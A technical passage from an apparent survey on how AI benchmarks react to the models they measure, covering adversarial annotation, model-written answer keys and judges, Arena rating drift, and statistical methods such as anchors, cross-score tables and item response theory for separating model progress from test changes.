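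Attackers who share tools can also do more damage than any of them could alone. Suppose five testers each break a defense on 10% of the items. An attacker who obtains all five tools can break it on 10% of the items if the testers all broke the same ones, and on 50% if the testers' items don't overlap. Averaging the testers' results gives 10% in both cases.

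## What happens when reference data absorb the models' outputs?

Attackers, and annotators who hunt for failures, change a test so that the model they face does worse on it. But a model's score can also rise without any change in its answers, if the benchmark's answer key, judge or user base becomes more like the model.

### Answer keys written with a model's help

Suppose organizers pay people to write the correct answers for a test, and some of them copy a model's answer instead. The questions stay the same, so the distribution map affects only the key. Let $a$ be the share of keys copied from model φ, and let all the others be right. If $e_\theta$ is the true error rate of model θ, and $d(\varphi,\theta)$ is the share of questions on which the two models answer differently, then

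$$\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)=(1-a)\,e_\theta+a\,d(\varphi,\theta).$$

φ always matches reference answers taken from its own outputs, so its measured error rate drops to $(1-a)e_\varphi$. Filling a test with items that φ gets wrong has the opposite effect and raises its measured error rate.

The effect on a rival depends on how often it disagrees with φ. If φ gets 20% of questions wrong and a rival gets 10% wrong, with independent errors and never the same wrong answer, the two models differ on 28% of questions. If annotators then copy 30% of the answer keys from φ, the measured error rates are 14% for φ and 15.4% for the rival. φ ranks above the more accurate rival once the copied share passes about 26%.

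Annotators who edit a draft do less damage than those who copy it. If they correct four out of five mistakes in the drafts, the measured rates are 18.8% and 11.1%, and the models' order doesn't change. But this calculation assumes that each question has one right answer. A text can have many good translations or summaries, and software that scores them by their closeness to a reference text can favor the model that wrote the draft even when the draft is flawless. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* reports a simulation with model-written references in which most scores rose.

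*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) are about crowdsourced data that language models may have helped write. A search found no measurements of how much such help has raised scores on a live benchmark.

A developer who could influence the key would have reason to exaggerate, like the optimal coin forecaster. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) finds that strong feedback can make certainty the best forecast. Suppose a yes-or-no event would happen 60% of the time without feedback, and feedback changes its probability to the average of 60% and the forecast. The best forecast is then 100%. It raises the event's probability to 80% and gives an expected squared loss of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecast of 60%.

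The incentive depends on when scoring happens. Tsoy and colleagues show that if a forecaster makes only one forecast and is scored before it has affected the event's probability, the best forecast is the current probability. By analogy, a developer scored on the current key gains from steering that key only if the next edition of the test also matters.

### Judges that learn from the models they judge

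Many open-ended tests have no answer key and use a language model to pick the better of two answers. If organizers replace this judge with a newer model trained partly on θ's outputs, D(θ) consists of the same prompts with the new judge's verdicts. θ's score would probably rise, as would the scores of models that write like it. Since one model's win is another's loss, the remaining models' scores would fall.

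Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models (the teachers) then judged the resulting students against each other. For each pair of teachers, the researchers measured how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate under both, as a percentage of that average. For example, a student that wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other has an average of 50%, so the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average.

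The excess, averaged over two benchmarks, was between 16% and 28% in four of the six comparisons. It was close to zero in the other two, which paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3. If those two judges have similar preferences, that would explain the result, because the measure only detects preferences that differ between the judges. The bias grew with the share of generated text in a student's training data, and the smallest students benefited most. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up surface features such as formatting.

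In this experiment the student models became more like the judges, whereas in a reacting benchmark the judge would become more like the models it scores. The paper's definition of related models covers that case too, but its main experiment used a fixed set of judges from 2024. I found no study that followed a live benchmark through a change of judge and measured how much the new judge favored the models it had learned from.

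### Ratings against a changing field

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a single strength. On the scale familiar from chess, which *SciArena* (2025) also uses, model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}},$$

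where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their ratings. A model that is 200 points ahead of its rivals wins 76% of its battles. If those rivals then train on its answers and come within 50 points, it wins only 57%. The distribution map here covers the field of opponents, and a strong model's raw win rate falls as the field learns from it.

The rating formula, which is meant to correct for the strength of opponents, uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, describes the result as score drift, in which a rating of 1200 may not mean the same thing as it did six months earlier. *CHARM* (2025) compared the Arena ratings of two existing models on two dates and found that one had gained 43 points and the other 62. Most of that movement was common to both, and the remaining 19 points would change the predicted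 win rate between two evenly matched models by only about three percentage points.

The correction also assumes that a model's strength is the same for every kind of task. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a case where it varies. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another, and battles shift over time from mostly the first kind to the second. If D leaves halfway, B's rating counts its early wins but not the defeats it would have suffered later. On an even mix of tasks, B would beat D 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points, while a 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of 382. D's departure changed the ranking of all four models in the simulation.

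Models often leave the Arena. Singh and colleagues found that the organizers had cut 205 of 243 public models to almost no battles without announcing it. The stated policy lets them retire a model when newer or better ones are available, so the models in the Arena affect which ones stay. These removals can raise or lower any one model's rating.

Ratings can still be useful. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo, a simpler system that updates ratings after every game, predicts results well even though real game records also violate the Bradley–Terry assumptions. However, a rating that predicts the next game well may not be comparable to a rating from a year earlier.

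#### What the Arena audit found

Singh and colleagues drew on two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. Their best-known findings are about developers adapting to the leaderboard rather than the leaderboard changing in response to models.

Some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margins of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Choosing the higher score is the same kind of overfitting as picking the best of 500 spam filter variants.

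Companies can also train on the prompts that Arena users send to their models. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an automated judge, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. In performative prediction, this is learning, because the prompts did not change in response to the models. Recent prompts are useful to a developer partly because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

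*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes beyond the evidence when it concludes from the audit that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers. The MMLU scores suggest that skill on Arena prompts is specific to those prompts, but a model could also win votes on Arena because its answers suit the questions users ask there.

### Users who stay when the answers are good

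Ratings also depend on who votes. Suppose a system serves two groups of equal size and answers correctly 90% of the time for group A and 70% for group B, so its overall accuracy is 80%. Satisfied users bring their friends and disappointed ones leave. If each group's share grows in proportion to its accuracy, A makes up about 93% of users after ten rounds, and overall accuracy has risen to 88.5%, although the model has not changed. The distribution map raises the score by changing the mix of users.

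Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, use the mathematics of natural selection to study this process, treating a group's accuracy as its fitness. They prove that with a fixed model, overall accuracy never ends up lower than it began, and in the long run only the group with the highest accuracy remains.

Their main theorem shows that retraining generally does not rescue the other groups. If the developer always deploys the most accurate model available for the current mix of users, only one group survives in any stable equilibrium, though retraining can change which group that is. Several groups can also coexist in an equilibrium, but it is unstable, so a small change in the mix leads to further movement away from it.

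To see why, suppose the developer can choose between a model that is right 90% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, and another with these figures reversed. When 51% of users belong to A, the first model is more accurate overall. Deploying it makes A grow, which increases that model's advantage. In general, any fixed model's overall accuracy is a linear function of the groups' shares. The best available accuracy at each point is the highest of these lines, so it is convex and peaks at the ends, where all users belong to one group.

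Practical training methods can change this outcome. Saig and Rosenfeld trained an image classifier for two groups of users, one with ordinary photos and the other with mirror images of them. Accuracy was 92.6% with one group alone and 93.5% with an even mix, because each group's images improved accuracy on the other's. The mix was still unstable. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits and some wrong labels, a network that largely memorized its training data produced a stable mix. The images were real, but the researchers simulated users joining and leaving.

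I also found no evidence of this effect on a live leaderboard. The mix of Arena users has changed, since Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But we can't tell from prompt counts whether good answers attracted these users. The share of Chinese prompts, for example, peaked when the organizers opened a Chinese leaderboard.

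### When the sample agrees and the population does not

A developer usually tries a model on a limited group before releasing it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what such a trial can show if the trial group, the wider population, or both react to the model. One example is a navigation app that tests its predictions on drivers in San Francisco before offering them to the whole Bay Area.

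Consider first a sample that reacts while the population, with distribution $D_0$, stays as it was. The developer starts with $n$ people and retrains on their changing data until it has model $\hat\theta_T$, the $T$-th in the series. In any one round, at most $m$ of them change. With high probability,

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\hat\theta_T,D_0)-\min_\theta\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D_0)\;\le\;S(n)+L\,L_a\,\Delta\,K_T\Big(\frac{m}{n}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

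The left side is how much worse the model does on the population than the best available model. $S(n)$ is ordinary sampling error, which vanishes as the sample grows. In the last term, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, $L_a$ limits how fast the best fit changes with the data, and Δ is the largest possible distance between two data points. The exponent depends on the version of earth mover's distance, and $p=1$ gives the usual one. A larger sample does not shrink this term unless the share of people who react also shrinks.

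The factor $K_T=1+r+\dots+r^{T-2}$, with $r=\varepsilon(1+L_a)$, accounts for repeated retraining (it is zero for the first model). If $r$ is 0.5, $K_T$ stays below 2. If $r$ is 2, it is 15 for the fifth model. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a limited sensitivity ε, but it doesn't require knowing how people react.

If both the trial group and the wider population react to a model, the worst case is that they react in opposite ways. Drivers in San Francisco trust the app and behave as it predicts, so the trial goes well, but drivers elsewhere distrust it and do the opposite. The same can happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a model's error rate would be 20% without any reactions. A pilot panel that uses the model's own drafts as references might measure 15%, and attackers might raise the rate to 25% after release. Each reaction shifts the result by five points, so the pilot underestimates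 the error rate after release by ten.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. A job center might predict who will stay unemployed and send those people to training, which helps them find work and makes the prediction wrong. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had changed in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. If these changes are treated as reactions to a model, the loss on the population exceeds the loss on the sample by at most 0.3, with 95% confidence. Sampling error contributes 0.01 to this bound and the reaction contributes 0.29. A forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, so a reaction by 3% of the people is enough to make the guarantee weak, though the actual gap may be much smaller. The researchers present the figures only as an illustration, because applying the bounds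 would require records of past predictions.

In a partly simulated version, they assigned between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training that always worked. The more people the program helped, the weaker the bound's guarantee became for the next round of predictions. They advise keeping the initial model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using later rounds to estimate how many people react.

### Language models trained on generated text

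Developers of language models face a similar loop when their training data include text from earlier models. Hardt, whose stable-signal theorem came up in connection with strong reactions, treats human text as the signal here. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities with which human text continues from a given context, and $P_t$ those of the model after round $t$. If a share $\lambda_t$ of the next training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, a perfect fit gives

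$$P_{t+1}=(1-\lambda_t)P^*+\lambda_tP_t.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from human text by $\lambda_t$. The influence of the starting model fades completely if and only if some round uses human text alone or the shares of fresh human text, $1-\lambda_t$, add up to infinity. Any constant positive share is enough, and so is a shrinking share if it shrinks slowly enough that the sum is still infinite.

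Developers often keep their old data too, and Hardt shows that this slows the process because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing pool. If a share $\rho$ of the text added each round is human and the rest comes from the current model, the distance falls only in proportion to $t^{-\rho}$. The figures below follow from his formulas. The last row assumes that the starting pool is as large as one round's additions.

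| Fresh human text in each round | Old data | Distance left after 44 rounds | Distance left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Discarded | 1% | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Discarded | 2% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | Discarded | 51% | 50% |
| 10% | Kept | 71% | None |

In the last row, halving the remaining distance takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

These results look more hopeful than the findings on model collapse. Hardt cites papers from 2024, including one by Shumailov and colleagues, in which repeated training on generated text made models lose part of the range of human language or degenerate in other ways. The disagreement comes largely from his assumption of unlimited data and a perfect fit, under which a model trained only on its own output does not change.

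With finite data it can change. A word that makes up one in a thousand words has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will never write it, and neither will the model's successors unless fresh or stored human text brings it back. Hardt also cites work in which fresh or accumulated human data stabilized training. This fits his result, because in his formulas old data slow the approach to $P^*$ only when the starting model was wrong. If the first pool was entirely human text, the first model already matches $P^*$, and later generated text does not move it.

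The same recursion applies when a developer trains on a partly copied answer key. If 30% of the key always comes from the latest model, each perfect fit to the key removes 70% of the remaining distance from the correct answers, and four rounds remove 99%. Such a key works well for training, even though it understates the current model's error rate by 30% in every round.

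## How can a model's progress be separated from the test's own movement?

Suppose a benchmark publishes one score for each new model, always on the newest version of its test. Model A scores 50% on items that annotators wrote to defeat A. A year later its successor, B, scores 50% on items that annotators wrote to defeat B. B may be no better than A, or it may be much better and face a much harder test. Two more scores help to tell these cases apart: B's on the old test and A's on the new one. With invented numbers, the full set might look like this:

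| Model | Test provoked by A | Test provoked by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 |
| B | 72 | 50 |

A cross-score table lists every model's score on every version of a test. Each entry is the percentage of correct answers, or 100 minus the decoupled risk in percent. The published scores are on the diagonal, with model A scoring 50 on the old test and model B scoring 50 on the new one. Replacing A with B on the old test raises the score from 50 to 72, and then switching B to the new test lowers it back to 50. The published score stays flat because the 22-point gain from the model is cancelled by a 22-point loss from the change in the test.

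But we could also change the test first. A's score then rises from 50 to 58, and replacing A with B brings the score back to 50. In this order, the test became 8 points easier and the model 8 points worse. Both calculations are correct, so we can't tell from these four scores alone which model is better.

### Each test is biased against its target

The two routes disagree because annotators look for items that their target fails. Suppose this costs the target $p$ points on its own test, with the same $p$ for both models, and that B is otherwise $g$ points better than A on any test. B's lead on A's test is then $g+p$, and on B's own test it is $g-p$:

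$$g+p=22,\qquad g-p=-8.$$

The solution is $g=7$ and $p=15$. For a model that neither test targeted, the new test would be 7 points harder.

The four scores cannot show whether the penalties are equal. If they differ, we know only that they add up to 30 points, and B's true gain could be anywhere from −8 to 22. A test written in response to a third model, C, narrows that range because nobody chose its items to defeat A or B. If A scores 55 on that test and B scores 62, B's gain is 7 points, which suggests that the penalties are equal.

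C has to be unrelated to both models. In their filtering experiment, Phang and colleagues found that models did worse when they shared a pretrained base with the target, so a test aimed at a close relative of A would probably penalize A too. They advise scoring a wide range of models and not using the target to judge a test's difficulty.

A's test may also favor B because B's developer could have trained B on it, whereas A was finished before annotators wrote the items.

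### A cross-score table from real annotators

*Adversarial NLI* reports enough scores to build such a table for the RoBERTa models that annotators tried to fool in the second and third rounds. The first-round target was BERT, an older model.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of round 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Target of round 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |

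The two target models scored almost the same on the tests aimed at them, 19.3 in round 2 and 20.4 in round 3. But the newer model scored 25.0 points higher than the older one on the round 2 test and 1.6 points lower on the round 3 test. Its score fell by 23.9 points from the round 2 test to the round 3 test. On the round 1 test, which was aimed at neither model, the newer one scored 2.5 points higher, not much more than the sampling error for a test of 1,000 items. On the ordinary tests SNLI and MNLI, their scores differed by at most 0.1 points.

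Not all of the 25 points come from bias against the older model. The newer one had trained on data from round 2, which would help even a model that nobody had targeted. BERT, which was not the target in that round, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Adding the round 2 training data raised its score on the round 2 test by 12.6 points, from 32.6 to 45.2. The other 12 points of RoBERTa's gain may reflect the older model's disadvantage, but the two architectures may not benefit equally from the same data. The third round also introduced news, fiction and other new kinds of text, so part of the 23.9-point loss comes from the organizers' choice of text.

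*Beat the AI* (2020) collected 36,000 reading-comprehension questions written against three progressively stronger models. Phang and colleagues found that questions written against the stronger models were generally harder for all the models they scored. *Beat the AI* also gives some reason to trust a test written against a third model, because much of what annotators learned by attacking one model also applied to another. After training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, on questions it had failed after ordinary training. It scored 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

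### Which scores answer which question?

| Question | Scores to use |
|---|---|
| Is B more capable than A? | Both models on one test, ideally provoked by neither |
| How well will B hold up after attackers adapt to it? | B on the test provoked by B |
| How well will B do on the day it replaces A? | B on the test provoked by A |
| Has the test become harder? | An unrelated model on both tests |

Comparing models' capabilities requires scores from a single column of the cross-score table, where the test stays the same. Along the diagonal, both the model and the test change, so a more capable model can score lower, as happened in the simulated benchmark by Demirel and colleagues.

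The diagonal scores are the ones that matter for the security of a deployed system. If A and B are safeguards and both score 50, attackers who have had time to adapt get through B as often as they got through A. B's score of 72 on the old attacks applies only until attackers adapt. The two diagonal scores are comparable only if the attackers had similar skills, tools and time in both rounds.

A ranking from one column may not hold in another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging leaderboards by how well their rankings predict rankings on new tasks. It cites a competition among 149 teams with public and hidden tests. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track. The confidence interval for the execution track ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so that result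 shows very little.

### Keep some items unchanged

Organizers can put the same items in every edition and compare models on these anchors. If model A gets 60% of the anchors right and model B gets 67%, that is a gain of 7 points regardless of how the rest of the test changed. The standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points with 200 anchors and about 1.5 with 2,000, if we treat the two scores as independent. The actual error is usually smaller because both models answer the same items and tend to miss the same ones.

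An anchor works only if it measures the same thing in old and new models. If its answer leaks into training data, new models will get it right without being more capable. Psychometricians, who study test design, look for differential functioning, meaning that an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, used ten benchmarks as anchors. It grouped models by calendar year and found differential functioning in six of the nine benchmarks it could test. Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release would be more direct, but seven of the ten had no scores for earlier models. A benchmark with differential functioning has not necessarily leaked, since some tasks may also be unusually easy for models built in a new way.

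Anchors also become too easy. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) calibrated its items' difficulty against models available in August 2026, aiming for scores between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, only 29 of 108 models on one of its leaderboards were in that range, while 22 were above it. Because it had published a difficulty estimate for each item, users can select a harder subset without writing a new test. This suggests that anchors should cover a wide range of difficulty, including some that no current model can solve.

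Estimates of item difficulty can be fairly stable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined the results of 122 models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The estimates changed relatively little when the researchers resampled the models or left out one developer at a time. They also looked for items on which otherwise strong models did worse than weak ones. Such an item may have a wrong answer key and should not serve as an anchor.

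A test scored by a language model also needs an anchor for the judge. Patel and colleagues point out that organizers can't detect a change in the judge without some scoring that doesn't depend on a judge. One system they describe uses fixed rules to check an AI agent's actions against solutions that people wrote in advance. On 450 hand-labeled runs, it had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. This method works for tasks with checkable steps but not for essays.

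### Score the old models again

Organizers can link editions of a benchmark by running old models on each new one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this method to put separately analyzed parts of a benchmark on one scale. The method is hard to use with human examinees, who can rarely answer every item, but a model with frozen parameters can take any number of tests without learning from them.

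Rescoring is feasible on a large scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, with complete responses on all eight from 169 models. But companies withdraw old models, and a service may change a model without changing its name. If only the answer key or the judge has changed, organizers can mark stored answers again without rerunning the model.

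The new edition is still biased against its target, and rescoring old models won't show by how much unless some of them are unrelated to the target. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, checked for the opposite bias, comparing 15 models from the five families used for filtering with three from other families to see whether its construction had favored the families involved. The results differed greatly, which the paper attributes to strong Claude and GPT models rather than to the filtering. With only three outside models, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Filtering the same pool separately with each family, then scoring every family on each version, would give a better answer.

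### Link the tests with a statistical model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link benchmarks even though most models have taken only some of them. They adapt item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, and apply it to whole benchmarks:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

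Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with $D_b = 1.60$ and $\alpha_b = 1$, the formula gives a score of 50% for GPT-4 and 74% for GPT-5.

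Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does a suitable rescaling. Ho and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (The creators of WinoGrande had filtered it adversarially. That doesn't matter for the zero point, because shifting the whole scale leaves the differences between models the same.)

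They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on different models taking the same benchmarks. If model A had taken only A's test and model B only B's test, we could raise B's capability and the difficulty of its test together by any amount without changing either predicted score.

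#### What linking does to a reacting benchmark

Suppose organizers also score B on A's test but never run A on B's test. With slopes of 1, the three scores fit the formula perfectly and put B ahead by 0.94 units. The fit gives no sign that A's test was biased against A. Adding the fourth score shows that B leads on A's test and trails on its own, a pattern the formula can't produce with any positive slopes. The best compromise among the four scores, fitted on the scale of $C$ and $D$, puts B ahead by 0.31 units and misses each score by 7 or 8 points. Both models do worse than predicted on their own tests and better on the other's.

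If ten successive models repeated this pattern, links based on the three available scores each time would give 9.4 units of progress instead of 3.1. A benchmark with a constant bias against its targets would overstate progress threefold, even though its published scores stayed flat.

Organizers could estimate the bias from results on single items. *CurveShift* (2026) uses an item-level model with one extra term to test whether newer models do better on hard items than their overall ability predicts. For a reacting benchmark, the extra term could instead mark the items written against the model under test:

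$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(m\text{ solves }i)=\theta_m-d_i-\kappa\,T_{mi}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is the item's difficulty, $T_{mi}$ is 1 if annotators wrote item $i$ against model $m$ and 0 otherwise, and logit is the inverse of σ. The penalty κ is comparable to $p$, but it is measured on the ability scale instead of in percentage points. If annotators targeted several models and every model was scored on every item, one could also check whether κ is the same for all the targeted models.

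Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not fully describe a model's capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on the visual GeoBench. They also use average scores instead of results on single items, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few high scores exist for them. This problem will often affect tests that annotators have just written against the best model.

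*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines anchors with items tailored to each model. A fixed panel of models sets the scale for an anchor set. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, the method generates items near the limit of that model's ability and places them on the same scale. Estimating ability from the same answers that determined which items to keep can bias the result. A model that answers somewhat at random will have failed some of those items by bad luck, so it should answer them again before they count.

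### Write items against a random mixture

Organizers can also spread the bias over several models. For each attempt, the platform picks one of $k$ models at random for the annotator to fool. If a model scores $p$ points lower on items aimed at it, and items aimed at the others are no harder for it than usual, its score on the whole test falls by only $p/k$ points. With $p=15$ and five models, that is 3 points each. Equal penalties cancel in comparisons among the five, but a sixth model outside the mixture would have a 3-point advantage.

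*Adversarial NLI* used a mixture of RoBERTa models as targets, but they differed only in their random starting points. They still scored far below chance, and *Adversarial NLI* took this as evidence that the annotators had found weaknesses common to that kind of model. Mixing architectures should spread the bias across more kinds of model, but the mixture also needs new models as the field develops, and each addition changes the test.

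Recording which model each annotator faced would let researchers sort the mixture's items by target and fill every column of a cross-score table at once, with the same annotators, instructions and dates. But dividing 1,000 items evenly among five targets leaves only 200 per column, and the sampling error of a single score can then reach 3.5 points.

### Measure the reaction directly

The same random assignment can show how strongly a benchmark reacts. Hardt and colleagues point out that the effect of any one action by a firm is a lower bound on its performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause. Suppose a random half of the annotators write items against A and the other half write items against B during the same month. If 32% of the items against A and 50% of those against B test arithmetic, replacing A with B changes at least 18% of the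 items from other topics to arithmetic. If each such change counts as a distance of 1, the performative power is at least 0.18.

Sampling alone would produce some difference even if both groups faced A, so organizers should compare the result with what they get by splitting the A group in two. Even a convincing lower bound can't show that a developer has little to gain from steering, because that would require an upper bound over all the models it could release.

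Organizers with a single group of annotators could alternate the models. Suppose the annotators face A, B, A and B in four successive months, and arithmetic makes up 30%, 50%, 34% and 54% of their items. The share is 18 points above the average of the months on either side in the second month and 18 points below it in the third. This comparison cancels out the outside drift of 2 points a month. However, annotators who remember tricks from the previous month will make the difference between the models harder to measure.

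*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for distinguishing the effects of predictions from outside drift in streams of data. The method, CheckerBoard, divides cases into groups by some feature and gives each group a fixed prediction, regardless of the model's output. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions. If predictions attract or repel similar cases, the number of cases in each group should change with the swaps, whereas outside drift would not be expected to follow them.

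In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, the method detected reactions more reliably when it waited longer between swaps. It also reported a reaction in up to 20% of runs where there was none, although the threshold for each statistical test was 1%. The method requires a service to give some people arbitrary predictions, which a hospital could hardly do. A benchmark can avoid this problem by alternating real models.

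Annotators also improve with practice, and a control group that always faces the same model helps account for this. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), one group wrote items against a model that the researchers updated after every round, while a control group kept working against the original version. Changes in the control group's items can't be a response to updates, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of updating. The researchers were collecting training data, but the design would work equally well for a test.

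### When are ordinary records enough?

An evaluator without experimental data has to work from records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when records are enough to estimate the average outcome for a case with features $x$ if its prediction were set to $\hat y$, including values of $\hat y$ that the deployed model never gave such a case. They assume that predictions change outcomes but not the cases themselves.

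Suppose the outcome averages $x+0.5\hat y$, and the deployed model always predicts $\hat y=x$. The recorded outcomes then average $1.5x$. They would look the same if predictions had no effect and the outcome averaged $1.5x$ regardless. For a new model that predicts $2x$, the first explanation implies an average outcome of $2x$ and the second $1.5x$. More data from the deployed model won't distinguish the two explanations, because the model always makes the same prediction for a given $x$.

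The paper identifies three situations that break this tie:

- **Random predictions.** If the model adds noise, similar cases receive different predictions. The records can then answer questions about any new model whose predictions had some chance of occurring under the old one.
- **A model more complex than the direct effect.** If the direct effect of $x$ is a straight line but the model predicts $x^2+x$, only the effect of the prediction can explain a curve in the outcomes.
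- **Predictions in steps.** If the prediction jumps at a cutoff while everything else changes smoothly, a jump in the outcome at that point comes from the prediction.

The last two situations also require the effects of features and predictions to add together without interacting. In experiments that combined census data with simulated reactions, the researchers could forecast outcomes under a new model in all three situations by treating the prediction as an input. When none of the three situations held, including the prediction made the forecasts worse than leaving it out.

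All of this requires a record of the predictions. The theory also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect others, which would be false if annotators exchanged tricks. It assumes too that predictions don't change the cases, so it doesn't cover annotators who choose new questions. It better fits annotators who write the answer key. Organizers could show them a model's draft answers on a random half of the questions. If the model's measured error rate is 20% without drafts and 14% with them, showing the drafts has lowered it by 6 points.

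### Estimate the feedback from two updates

Hardt's two-step estimate needs no experiment, but it relies on his stable-signal model, in which the outcome averages a fixed signal plus $b$ times the current forecast (he writes β for $b$). Under retraining with a penalty δ, every change in the forecast is $b/(1+\delta)$ times the previous one, so three successive forecasts reveal $b$:

$$b=(1+\delta)\,\frac{f_2-f_1}{f_1-f_0}.$$

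Suppose the forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 0.2, and δ = 1. The changes are 0.5 and −0.3, their ratio is −0.6, and $b$ is therefore −1.2. Since the first forecast was 0, the second was half the signal, so the signal is 1. The stable forecast without the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{1-b}=\frac{1}{2.2}=0.4545.$$

The developer can deploy this forecast immediately, although plain retraining would never reach it. For a model that makes many predictions, Hardt replaces the ratio with a weighted average over all cases. If the feedback differs between cases, the same calculation works separately for each case whose prediction changed in the first step.

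The estimate fails if the environment also drifts, because the formula counts the whole second change as feedback. Suppose the signal rises from 1 to 1.6 between the two updates. The forecasts are then 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the formula gives $b=0$, as if nobody reacted, and a stable forecast of 1. The true feedback is still −1.2, and the stable forecast for the new signal is 0.727. Another round wouldn't reveal the error in this example, because the true values and the wrong estimate both give a next forecast of 0.5.

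Small errors can also distort the estimate of $b$. If sampling noise had made the last forecast 0.25 instead of 0.2, the estimate would have been −1.0. The problem gets worse as retraining converges, because the estimate then divides one tiny change by another. On a benchmark, the method could apply to a model that predicts user ratings and retrains on them, but not to a published accuracy score, which is not a forecast that the developer fits to new data.

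### What a benchmark's report should contain

Others can do these analyses only if the organizers keep the necessary records. For a reacting benchmark, a useful report would contain:

- the date of each item and the exact model that annotators faced or a filter used, including its settings;
- how the platform chose that model, with the probabilities if the choice was random;
- the number of failed attempts as well as successful ones, the time spent, and any changes in instructions or annotators;
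- which items carried over from earlier editions, and which models influenced the answer key or the judge;
- every model's result on every item, including old models on new items, along with the stored answers;
- separate scores for anchors, ordinary items and the items provoked by each target;
- what developers have disclosed about training on earlier editions.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the general case for publishing results by item. Organizers who worry about leaks can publish the results table with item numbers and keep the questions private. An outside analyst could still compare models on a fixed set of items and estimate the penalty for being the target, but could not check whether the answer keys are right.
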